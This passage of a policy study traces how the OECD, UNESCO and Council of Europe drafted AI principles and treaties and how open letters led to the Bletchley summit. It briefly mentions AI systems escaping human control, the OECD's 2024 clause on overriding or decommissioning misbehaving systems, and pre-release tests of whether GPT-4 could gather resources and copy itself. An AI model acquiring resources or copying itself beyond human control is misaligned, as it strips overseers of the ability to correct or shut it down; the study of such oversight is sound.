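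The numbers do not show who attended, who spoke or whose wording survived. A few roles probably mattered more than the totals. Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired both the expert group and the committee that negotiated the text afterwards. According to the OECD's summary of a 2021 ministerial event, a speaker took pride in Korea's part in the principles because of Min's role as chair (OECD, 2022). Four people moderated the two subgroups, which covered the definition of AI and the life of an AI system. Three came from national delegations and the fourth from a French research institute.

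The secretariat does not appear on the list, although staff may have chosen some of the people on it. The OECD invited thirteen members as individual experts, including those from DeepMind and OpenAI and all five in the academic row, but the list does not show who at the OECD issued the invitations. The OECD says the secretariat picks additional experts for the larger network that followed, to balance disciplines, sectors, regions and gender. If the secretariat did the same in 2018, staff selected those thirteen, almost a quarter of the group.

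### The advisory channels

Most of the other non-government members came through four standing advisory bodies. Business at OECD, often known by its older acronym BIAC, represents companies, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee represents labour. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents campaign groups and other non-profits, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee represents engineers and standards bodies. All four take part in the committee's working party on AI and nominate people to its expert groups.

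These bodies have better access than the campaigners in Geneva, because their nominees sit in the group that prepares the draft. Under the 2024 rules, each may appoint up to two members to an expert group, the same number as a member country. They still have no vote in the Council.

The rules also favour whoever writes the draft. An expert group can settle a point by "rough consensus", meaning that a majority agrees and only a minority objects. Once a comment period has closed, participants should not reopen a question unless the group agrees that new information justifies it. Experts are unpaid and give at least two and a half hours a month, which a company can make part of somebody's job more easily than a small charity can. Experts may not release the group's papers without permission, so researchers will usually have trouble finding successive drafts to compare.

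Taking part in OECD discussions has not always given outside groups the text they wanted. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, by the civil society network OECD Watch, describes two years of advocacy by civil society and unions over later guidance on how companies should check for harm from AI. OECD Watch was disappointed that the final text left out many human and environmental risks.

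### Tracing the safety principle

The OECD's principle on "robustness, security and safety" is a good test of outside influence because two well-known sets of principles had covered the subject just before it. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed them. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came from the Public Voice, a civil society coalition linked to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group.

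| Text | Wording on safety or control |
|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime, and verifiably so where applicable and feasible" |
| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | An institution must "terminate the system if human control of the system is no longer possible" |
| OECD, 2019 | "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" |
| OECD, 2024 addition | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" |

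The Asilomar wording and the OECD's 2019 text both ask for safety and security over a system's whole life, but the OECD text omits "verifiably". That is the demanding part of Asilomar's wording, because it would require developers to show that a system is safe. Smart Dubai's undated *AI Principles* matches Asilomar much more closely, saying that systems should be "verifiably secure and controllable throughout their operational lifetime". The OECD's word "lifecycle" could easily have come from the expert group, which had a subgroup on that topic.

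The timing fits, but there is little evidence of access. Nobody from the Future of Life Institute was listed in the expert group. Its principles could have reached the group indirectly, because The Public Voice listed them among the references for the Universal Guidelines, and a leading advocate of those guidelines was in the group.

States would probably have accepted a general safety principle anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2017) compared the Asilomar safety principle with the tests that regulators and buyers already expect a new car to pass. The OECD text applies to "foreseeable use or misuse", a phrase closer to the language of product-safety law than to anything in the Asilomar list. Both texts are concerned with finding out why a system failed, but they word this differently. Asilomar may have helped to make such ideas familiar,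 but the case that the OECD took its sentence from Asilomar is weak.

The backers of the Universal Guidelines had much better access. On 17 October 2018, CSISAC announced in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that it would propose the guidelines as a reference for OECD policy. They were published on 23 October, between the expert group's first two meetings. Marc Rotenberg, the head of EPIC, was a member of the group, and in November he urged senior officials from OECD countries to endorse the guidelines (EPIC 2018). EPIC had also sent them to the US National Science Foundation in its comments on American AI research strategy. Jim Kurose of that foundation co-moderated the OECD subgroup on the life of an AI system.

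Even so, the 2019 text did not include the guidelines' most distinctive safety demand, the duty to terminate a system that humans can no longer control. It mentions retirement only in a definition, which says that a decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" while it is operating, so the text allows retirement but does not require it.

A better match appears in the OECD's principle on human-centred values. The Universal Guidelines include a "Right to Human Determination", under which a person makes the final decision about an individual. In its 2019 text, the OECD recommended safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The guidelines are a plausible source because the phrase is unusual, the timing fits, and its advocate was in the expert group. But the OECD text treats human determination as one example of a safeguard, to be applied as the context requires, rather than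 as an individual's right. In 2024 governments replaced the phrase with "human agency and oversight", which is also the first requirement in the European Commission expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines.

### The shutdown clause of 2024

Ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024 and added a provision on stopping AI systems to the safety principle. Under the current version, mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate" so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour.

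This resembles the termination duty that campaigners had proposed in 2018, but the Universal Guidelines would oblige an institution to shut a system down once control is lost. The OECD text calls only for somebody to be able to intervene, although it covers many more situations. It also has a practical advantage, because an institution that has lost control of a system may be unable to shut it down unless the means of doing so were in place beforehand.

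The new clause's wording does not match the campaigners' proposal, and the drafters gave a different reason for the change. In its five-year review for the Council, the OECD (2024) proposed the clause in light of discussions about humans losing control of AI systems, which it called a key topic at the summit the United Kingdom convened in November 2023. The campaigners' proposal had been available for five years, but governments adopted something like it only after their own leaders had begun to discuss the problem. Kingdon's model would predict this sequence, except that the proposal seems to have supplied the idea at most.

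In 2019 the Council had told the committee to report back within five years, so the committee already had a date for considering changes before the summit. The summit added a topic to a revision that was going to happen anyway.

The OECD's questionnaire to governments for the review does not explain the clause very well. Although 46 countries had adopted the principles by then, only 17 respondents answered the question about the main opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the one about risks. Their main concerns were cybersecurity and disinformation, followed by bias and safety. Somebody working on the review probably connected the summit debate to the safety principle, but that person could just as easily have been a national delegate as a staff member.

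The review's description of the clause, dated 24 April, is almost word for word what ministers adopted nine days later, so ministers changed very little. Staff did not necessarily invent the clause, because delegates could have negotiated the wording in committee before the review reached ministers.

### Skilled staff or an easy text

One of two plausible readings of this history gives most of the credit to the secretariat. The OECD spent two years building a case for principles before governments began to negotiate them. It then convened an expert group four times in six months, and the committee approved a text a few weeks later. Few international negotiations on AI have moved from a decision to a finished text so quickly, and delegates had little time to start again from a different draft. Staff probably chose some of the experts and wrote much of what the committee considered.

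The other reading is that the principles were easy to accept. They are not binding, and they do not require companies to submit models for testing or admit inspectors. Four of the five principles in the 2019 text are limited to what is "consistent with the state of art". The safety principle rules out "unreasonable" risk without defining the term, and the preamble includes a commitment to preserve economic incentives to innovate. Companies had little to fear from these terms. Business at OECD later published a paper with seven examples of companies putting the principles into practice.

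Governments were also in charge throughout. Their officials formed the largest part of the expert group, and a vice-minister chaired it. The United States had three members, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Natorski's anonymous source recalled the chairman accommodating Washington, which supports this reading.

Governments gave up little by adopting the principles, which explains why nobody blocked them but not why the OECD had a text ready in 2019. Governments could just as easily have agreed to hold another conference. The staff's preparation probably explains the economic framing and much of the speed. The evidence that staff had independent power over the content is weak, because the record contains no sentence that the secretariat is known to have secured over a government's objection.

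### Keeping the principles in use

Governments can easily forget soft law once they have adopted it. The 2019 text made the committee responsible for monitoring how governments carried out the principles, and in February 2020 the OECD opened an online AI Policy Observatory to help. Twice a year the OECD asks officials in some 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies in a structured survey. The answers go into a public database that relates policies to the principles. By January 2024 the database listed 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them from the EU and the countries that had adopted the principles. The survey gives officials a regular reason to describe their work in the OECD's terms.

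Staff built other work around the observatory, including a network of experts, which had grown to more than 400 people by 2024, and a monitor that collects press reports of AI incidents. According to an OECD summary, Adam Murray of the US State Department chaired an early session of the network, and two members of the secretariat, Karine Perset and Nobu Nishigata, explained the goals. The OECD has since hosted a voluntary scheme in which AI companies report on their safety practices. Staff also continued to make the case for common rules in public. In *OECD & Trustworthy AI*, a December presentation, Perset (2022) argued that the "window of opportunity" for compatible national rules "is now".

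The observatory's figures are better evidence of activity than of influence. The 2024 review found progress across the principles, but some of its examples did not result from the OECD's work. Under transparency, for instance, it lists a French law from 2016, three years before the principles. It also lists, under safety, laws on self-driving cars, which governments would have needed anyway. Some governments complained that the principles were too general to turn into practical measures, and several said that managing the risks would require further steps such as regulation.

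The evidence of influence is better where another body used the text directly. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye reported drawing on the principles in their national AI strategies. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that the OECD hosted, made endorsing the principles' values a condition of membership, according to its OECD terms. The partnership merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024 and had 46 member countries by February 2026, according to the OECD.

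The OECD's definition of an "AI system" was probably the most consequential part of its text that others borrowed. The 2019 version covered systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. In November 2023 the OECD Council changed it to include systems whose objectives are implicit and those that generate content, such as text or images. According to the OECD's review, both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted the updated definition. Both are binding, so wording from a voluntary text now helps determine which products the law covers.

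## Drafting rules and civil society at UNESCO and the Council of Europe, 2019 to 2024

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and the Council of Europe both began work on AI rules in the autumn of 2019, a few months after the OECD had adopted its principles. UNESCO's member states adopted a voluntary text in November 2021, and the Council of Europe adopted a treaty in May 2024. Both bodies let campaigners take part early but left the final bargaining to governments. An important difference was that the United States had no vote at UNESCO, while the Council of Europe reportedly wanted its signature.

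### A procedure borrowed from bioethics

When UNESCO's staff came to write rules for AI, they could draw on a method they already had for genetics. The political scientist Annabelle Littoz-Monnet, in *International bureaucracies’ competence creep into bioethics*, traces this method to Federico Mayor, a biochemist who became Director-General in 1987. Mayor feared that businesses would commercialise the human genome. Member states had shown little interest in international standards on the subject, so officials presented bioethics as a matter of human rights, which UNESCO's constitution does cover. In 1993 the organisation set up the International Bioethics Committee, with 36 experts, to work out how to write a standard on the genome. The committee drafted a declaration on the genome, which states adopted in 1997, and two more declarations that followed in 2003 and 2005.

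Member states nominated candidates for the committee, but the Director-General chose among them, usually with the bioethics staff, and prepared the agenda in consultation with the committee's officers. Littoz-Monnet argues that the experts helped the staff by supplying knowledge the organisation lacked, lending it prestige, making moral questions look technical and giving it allies in member countries. Much of the prestige came from science. Three members had won the Nobel Prize in medicine and a fourth the prize in chemistry, while specialists in ethics were a tiny minority. Michèle Jean, a former president of the committee, told Littoz-Monnet that leaving the drafting to experts gave "an independent, depoliticized reading of the issue".

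The allies came from a UNESCO programme that began in 2005 and helped governments set up national bioethics committees. The programme had led to fourteen committees by the time Littoz-Monnet wrote, and UNESCO officials saw them as one of the main ways to put the declarations into practice. In an interview with Güngör, she argued that an international organisation's power is not fixed, because officials can add to its money, expertise and contacts.

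Littoz-Monnet's account is persuasive on how the staff worked, but it relies partly on interviews with officials and a former committee president, who have some reason to describe their work as important. In *Expert knowledge as a strategic resource* (2017), she says that officials can expand into unexpected subjects this way only when states are not deadlocked. Experts could not have settled the dispute over autonomous weapons in Geneva, for example.

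### From the experts to the governments

UNESCO's work on AI followed almost the same steps. The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, another of its advisory bodies, wrote a preliminary study in 2019. That November the General Conference, where all member states sit, asked the Director-General to prepare a Recommendation. In March 2020 she appointed a new expert group, which had 24 members according to Finextra's *Unesco agrees draft text for ethical AI*, a repost of a UNESCO press release. The experts met online because of the pandemic and finished a first draft in about six weeks.

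This time member states had asked for the text, so "competence creep" fits this case less well than it fits bioethics. But some of the staff were the same. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section supported the experts.

Outsiders could comment before governments began to negotiate. UNESCO published its *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) for consultation that summer, with a note that it did not necessarily represent member states' views. More than 800 people or groups responded online, over 500 people joined regional meetings, and about 500 more took part in public workshops. Together they produced more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised the text between August and early September, so they had about five weeks to deal with them. Staff probably sorted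 and summarised the comments, which would have given them some influence over which ones the experts noticed.

Governments then sent written comments on the revised draft and negotiated it online for a week in April 2021 and another in June. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers. The United States was one of the observers because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. Government officials negotiated at UNESCO only after the experts had finished, whereas at the OECD they had sat in the expert group itself.

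### What changed in the negotiation

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) differs in dozens of places from the experts' draft of September 2020. It is the published version of the text that states adopted in November 2021. Most of the changes probably date from the period when governments commented on the draft and negotiated. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which government experts approved on 25 June, already opens with the sentence that states adopted five months later.

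| Subject | Experts' draft, 2020 | Adopted text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | States should apply the text | States should apply it "on a voluntary basis" |
| Surveillance | No specific limit | AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes" |
| Testing | No general call for tests before sale | AI actors should test systems that may threaten human rights before putting them on the market |
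| Monitoring | By governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others | By "the relevant stakeholders as appropriate" |
| Discrimination | Names sexual orientation and gender identity | Names neither, but covers "any other grounds" |
| Market power | States should intervene against monopolies | States should prevent "abuse of dominant market positions" |
| Weapons | Lists "weaponization" among ethical issues | Lists "dual use" and "security and policing" instead |
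| New law | States should develop "an international legal framework" for cooperation | No such clause |

The negotiation somewhat softened the wording on companies. The experts had mentioned "large technology companies" in three places, including a warning that they might exploit poorer countries. The matching passages of the adopted text refer instead to "business enterprises", "technology companies" and market dominance. Under the final wording, having too large a share of a market is no longer a problem unless a company abuses it.

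Governments also limited what UNESCO's staff could do. They added wording that limits the text to questions of AI ethics "within UNESCO's mandate". The experts had wanted UNESCO to develop a "globally accepted" method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, but governments changed this to a "UNESCO methodology" for "interested" member states. These edits fit the principal-agent view of states restraining their staff. They are better evidence than the OECD case because two drafts show what the experts, working with staff, proposed and what states removed.

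Campaigners and other outside groups lost some recognition in the adopted preamble. The experts' version had named several of their texts, including the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning and a list of principles from the union federation UNI Global, as well as industry efforts such as the tenets of the Partnership on AI. The adopted version replaced these names with a general reference to frameworks from the private sector and non-governmental organisations.

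But the negotiated text is stronger than the experts' draft on several other points. The adopted version says that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", where the experts had asked only that a human make the final decision in such cases. It adds protection for whistle-blowers and a way for users to refuse an AI system and ask for a person. It also says that states should prohibit the use of a system if a public authority finds that it would violate human rights.

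The clause on testing is the part of the Recommendation closest to the safety norms that governments later discussed for frontier AI models. States agreed to it a year before ChatGPT came out. It is much narrower than the later proposals because it covers only systems already "identified as potential risks to human rights" and leaves the testing to the developers and others who work with the system, with no requirement that anyone check the results.

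The changes go in opposite directions partly because UNESCO's members wanted different things. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, studied the written positions and recordings of the talks. He divides the positions broadly into liberal ones and "sovereignist" ones, which stress each state's right to decide for itself. He attributes the compromise to the wider body of norms that delegates drew on, which already mixed the two outlooks, and to ambiguous wording, which allowed both sides to accept particular passages. The clause on discrimination looks like an example of such wording, because each government can choose whether to read gay rights into "any other grounds".

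The line on mass surveillance is fairly clear, so ambiguity does not explain why UNESCO's members accepted it. They include China and other governments that watch their own citizens closely. The words "on a voluntary basis" probably made the line easier to accept. It also lets each government decide what counts as mass surveillance.

The Berlin-based campaign group AlgorithmWatch welcomed the Recommendation. In *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, it praised the limits on mass surveillance and the passages on saving resources, which it said were missing from the European Commission's draft AI Act. The surveillance limits were not in the experts' draft. The passage on resources was, but the adopted text adds that AI should not be used where it does disproportionate harm to the environment. Some of the wording AlgorithmWatch liked best was therefore added while governments were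 in charge of the text. Campaigners may have persuaded a delegation to propose it, but comparing the two texts is not enough to establish that.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO had learned from its work on bioethics that a declaration needs people in each country to keep it in use. According to an internal evaluation (UNESCO 2017), its bioethics texts became the basis for two training programmes, one for national ethics committees and one for ethics teaching. Headquarters managed the programmes, and field offices helped carry them out. In their draft, the AI experts similarly proposed national commissions for the ethics of technology and a "readiness assessment" for each country.

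The negotiators kept the readiness assessment, but only for states that want one. It covers how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, including its laws, institutions, technical capacity and education. UNESCO published the method in 2023, and Chile was among the first countries to complete an assessment. The assessment gives ministries with few AI specialists practical help, along with UNESCO's list of what good policy should contain. Officials who complete it are likely to use the same headings when their country writes its AI strategy. The OECD's policy survey works in much the same way, but UNESCO can offer its assessment to many countries that the OECD does not reach.

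*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have adopted UNESCO's principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly aligned themselves with them in the Santiago Declaration. UNESCO helped to organise the 2023 meeting that produced the declaration, so the text reflects its staff's influence as well as the governments' own enthusiasm. Neither the declaration nor UNESCO's Recommendation is binding. Stronger evidence of influence would be a national law that follows the Recommendation on a point where the government had planned something else.

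### An open committee in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe worked differently because it was considering a treaty. In September 2019 its member states set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists Human Rights Watch, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, several lawyers' associations and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents business, as observers. It also lists the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit founded by Marc Rotenberg, who had earlier been a member of the OECD's expert group.

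In a 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site, observers recalled this period with some nostalgia. They wrote that they had attended every meeting for two years, made suggestions, and worked with national delegations and the secretariat. They did not get everything they wanted but reported "substantial progress". The committee's final report, in December 2021, set out the basic elements of a convention.

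AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* appeared the day after the committee's last session. In it, AlgorithmWatch and three partners, including the conference that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, expressed concern about the outcome and asked states to keep the upcoming treaty talks open to civil society.

### The drafting group closes its doors

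A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work on the treaty in April 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, its observers could include civil society groups, researchers, and companies that had a partnership agreement with the organisation, so a technology company had no higher formal status than a human rights group. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel attended the January 2023 session as observers, according to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The European Commission took an active part, and ICC noted "strong representation from civil society".

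But the committee was moving the drafting out of its plenary sessions. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains that observers could attend those sessions but not the drafting group, which was open only to states and others that might sign the treaty. This rule admitted the United States, which is not a member of the Council of Europe, but excluded groups that had worked on the subject in Strasbourg since 2020. It seems to have kept out some of the organisation's own bodies too. In a statement of 4 July 2023, published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, observers complained that states had excluded "Council of Europe member participants".

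Most accounts agree that the request came from outside Europe. The observers writing on Verfassungsblog blamed "the urging of non-Member States". Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites a report by the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources said that the secretariat was under pressure from the United States and wanted the country to sign the treaty. Natorski also names the United States. No official confirms the story on the record in any of these accounts, and the accounts may not be independent of one another. The story is still plausible, because the United States had an obvious means of applying pressure and the secretariat had a reason to give way.

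Delegates have ordinary reasons to prefer to negotiate in private. They can try out a concession without reading about it the next day, and they can withdraw it if their government objects. They also had a precedent in the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which outside countries, including the United States, had helped to write. Negotiations on that convention had begun in 1997, and the text was largely complete before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The observers were therefore not quite right when they argued that it was a bad model because states had drafted it shortly after the attacks. A better objection is that the cybercrime convention mainly helps police forces to cooperate, while the AI convention was supposed to protect people's rights.

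The committee reconsidered the arrangement but decided "not to revise" it, according to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*. It also stressed the need for an "inclusive and transparent" process and endorsed working methods that the chair had proposed. In its critique, CAIDP treats the later complaints as proof that the promise of such a process failed.

Observers were shut out of the drafting group, so they wrote letters and statements. AlgorithmWatch and six partners issued theirs for Data Protection Day, on 28 January. Civil society groups sent a written reply to a European Union statement about the draft, which CAIDP published. The civil society statement of July 2023 went to the committee's chair and secretariat just as they were about to release a new draft, according to *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, published by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit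 law. The signatories said that the exclusion broke the committee's own terms of reference, but they still wanted the treaty soon because the risks were growing and several governments had recently changed their positions.

The committee published drafts during 2023, although Euractiv's sources had expected observers to see the text only at the end. Campaigners could therefore read what states were considering and object to it, but they could not hear the arguments or suggest a compromise while delegates were still looking for one.

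### The clause on private companies

The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind states to regulate companies in the same way as public authorities. The drafts the committee released during most of 2023 did not sharply distinguish between the two. By December the draft contained alternative versions of the article on scope. Under one approach, the treaty would cover companies from the start. Under another, it would cover public authorities, and each state could decide whether to extend it to the private sector.

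The United States and several other non-European countries reportedly favoured the narrower approach, while the European Commission resisted a general exemption for companies. In early 2024, many civil society organisations and academics published an open letter asking states to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject broad exceptions for national security. Negotiators finished the text that March.

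The final clause, in Article 3, is a compromise with two levels of duty:

- A state that joins must apply the whole treaty to AI used by public authorities, and by companies acting on their behalf.
- For all other private AI, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

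Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change its declaration at any time. It cannot use the second option to escape human rights obligations it already has under other treaties.

The Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ around the world. In the United States, for example, constitutional rights mostly protect people from the government, and Congress would have to pass new laws before many of the same duties applied to companies. The United States would have been unlikely to ratify a treaty that required such laws. Governments that wanted flexibility could also point out that the clause does not exempt companies, since a state that did nothing about private AI would breach it.

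The critics had good replies. Private companies build most AI systems, including those that public authorities buy, so a lighter duty for them makes the treaty weakest where much of the risk arises. European human rights law already requires governments to protect people from abuses by private parties, and a new treaty could have spelled out what that means for AI. The clause also lets each state judge in the first instance whether its own measures are appropriate. A government might declare that voluntary promises by AI companies are enough, and the treaty has no court that could overrule it.

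The treaty requires states to manage the risks of AI systems. Where appropriate, they should require tests before a system's first use and after major changes, and they must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each state can choose whether to apply these provisions in full to companies that do not work for public authorities. A separate exception covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier developer's work on an unreleased model could therefore fall largely outside the treaty, even in a country that applies the provisions in full to private companies.

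### Signatures and legal force

Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the negotiators as the 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, among them Japan, Israel, Mexico and the United States. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, when ten parties signed: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that signed in early 2025.

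While a state that has signed the convention decides whether to ratify it, the state must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose but does not have to carry it out. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By the middle of 2025, no signatory had ratified it.

Once the treaty enters into force, it will bind only the parties that have ratified it. The European Union already regulates companies through its AI Act, so the flexible clause makes little difference there. It matters more in countries without a general AI law, which at the time of signing included the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The secretariat reportedly wanted an American signature and got one, but a signature without ratification creates almost no duties. If the Europeans agreed to weaken the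 clause in exchange for that signature, they have gained little so far.

UNESCO's Recommendation has been in effect since 2021 and all member states adopted it, but it is not law. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry added to a policy database in May 2026, still describes implementation of the UNESCO text as voluntary.

### What a seat in the drafting room was worth

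Campaigners would probably have lost the argument over private companies even if they had been in the room. Observers have no vote, and the American delegates could threaten not to sign whether or not campaigners were present. Publishing the drafts also gave critics several months to oppose the clause, and the European Commission took a similar position inside the talks, but companies were still not covered on equal terms. In the room, campaigners might have won small improvements, such as a definition of "appropriate measures" or a requirement to explain a change of declaration.

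The UNESCO case also suggests that access to an early draft gives campaigners less influence than it seems to. The consultation on the experts' text drew tens of thousands of comments, but governments later rewrote many of the text's most contested lines. Some of these changes helped the campaigners' causes. Because the United States had no vote and the text imposed no binding duties, delegates could agree to a sentence against mass surveillance that many of them would have opposed in a treaty. These two cases are not enough to determine which of those conditions mattered more.

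Closing the drafting sessions had a clearer effect on accountability. Natorski could study UNESCO's compromise from written positions and recorded debates, and anyone can compare the experts' draft with the result. For the Council of Europe text, the public can see that the scope article changed between 2023 and March 2024, but not which delegation first proposed "other appropriate measures" or what it offered in return. Voters in member states have to rely on leaks to learn whether their government defended the stronger version.

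## ChatGPT, the open letters and the Bletchley summit, 2022 to 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a plan that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Seven months later Britain, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed at the Bletchley Park summit that the most advanced AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The principles governments had adopted at the OECD and UNESCO contained little about catastrophe, and no AI system had caused one in the meantime.

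| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| 29 March | The British government publishes its plan for AI |
| 24 April | Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
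| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Britain announces that it will host a summit |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an order on AI, and the G7 publishes a code of conduct for developers |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley |

### How a product became a danger

In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT was at first a condition rather than a problem. It showed ministers and voters what a language model could do, but somebody still had to persuade them that later models might be dangerous. Campaigners and scientists did much of the persuading through two open letters.

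The first, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It cited the institute's own Asilomar principles of 2017 and called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused. Musk had just founded his own AI company, xAI, but had not announced it, as AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out.

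In the second letter, which was one sentence long, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center called for no specific action, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were able to sign, and did. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google a few weeks earlier to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

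Many computing professionals disagreed. Over 1,300 people signed a reply from BCS, the British professional body for computing, which begins by denying that AI is an existential threat. They wanted professional and technical standards for people who work on AI, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation. But a prime minister with no technical background could not easily dismiss a warning from the people who had built the technology, and it probably had some of the effect that a disaster has in other cases.

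Sunak also had political reasons to act. Britain had left the European Union and was looking for a role, and DeepMind was based in London. In June he told a technology conference that he wanted the country to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Sunak (2023) opened his closing remarks at the summit, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, with Alan Turing and the wartime codebreakers. A summit was also politically easy, since it required no legislation and no quarrel with the companies. The three streams therefore met without an accident to prompt them. Theories of advocacy suggest that it should be hard to campaign on a harm with a long and uncertain chain of causes. Bletchley is a counterexample, though a limited one, because the text it produced was not binding.

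### Proposals on the shelf

Most of what governments discussed at Bletchley was older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and non-profits published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They recommended outside auditors, shared records of AI incidents, and red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. A year later Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher in Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. Britain announced a body for roughly that purpose in November 2023.

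Specialists had also tried out the main method, testing models for dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a small Californian non-profit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In the same week that Sunak met the three chief executives, researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several research institutes published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. Officials who wanted to know what to do about extreme risk therefore had a worked-out proposal that AI companies had helped to write.

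A few rich donors had paid for much of this field. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million in November 2022, and it also funded the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. In 2017 it had pledged $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and received a seat on its board. The Future of Life Institute had other backers. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021.

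In AI safety, a handful of donors supported many of the groups that later gave governments the same advice, so that advice was less independent than one would assume from the number of organisations. In most fields, universities, government departments and industry fund rival groups of specialists.

### From research groups into government

Several people then moved into government. Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the new taskforce in June 2023. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies should slow down in the race to build "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, and the government said he had agreed to measures to manage conflicts of interest. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names Matt Clifford, who ran a firm that invests in start-ups, and Jonathan Black, a career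 official, as the prime minister's representatives for the summit.

Paul Christiano moved quickly from AI safety research into government. He worked at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center, advised Hogarth's taskforce in 2023 and joined the American government's AI safety institute in 2024. Jade Leung went from the Centre for the Governance of AI to OpenAI and then to the taskforce. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money from Skype, worked from outside the British government. He helped found the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre on existential risk, and led Anthropic's first large funding round.

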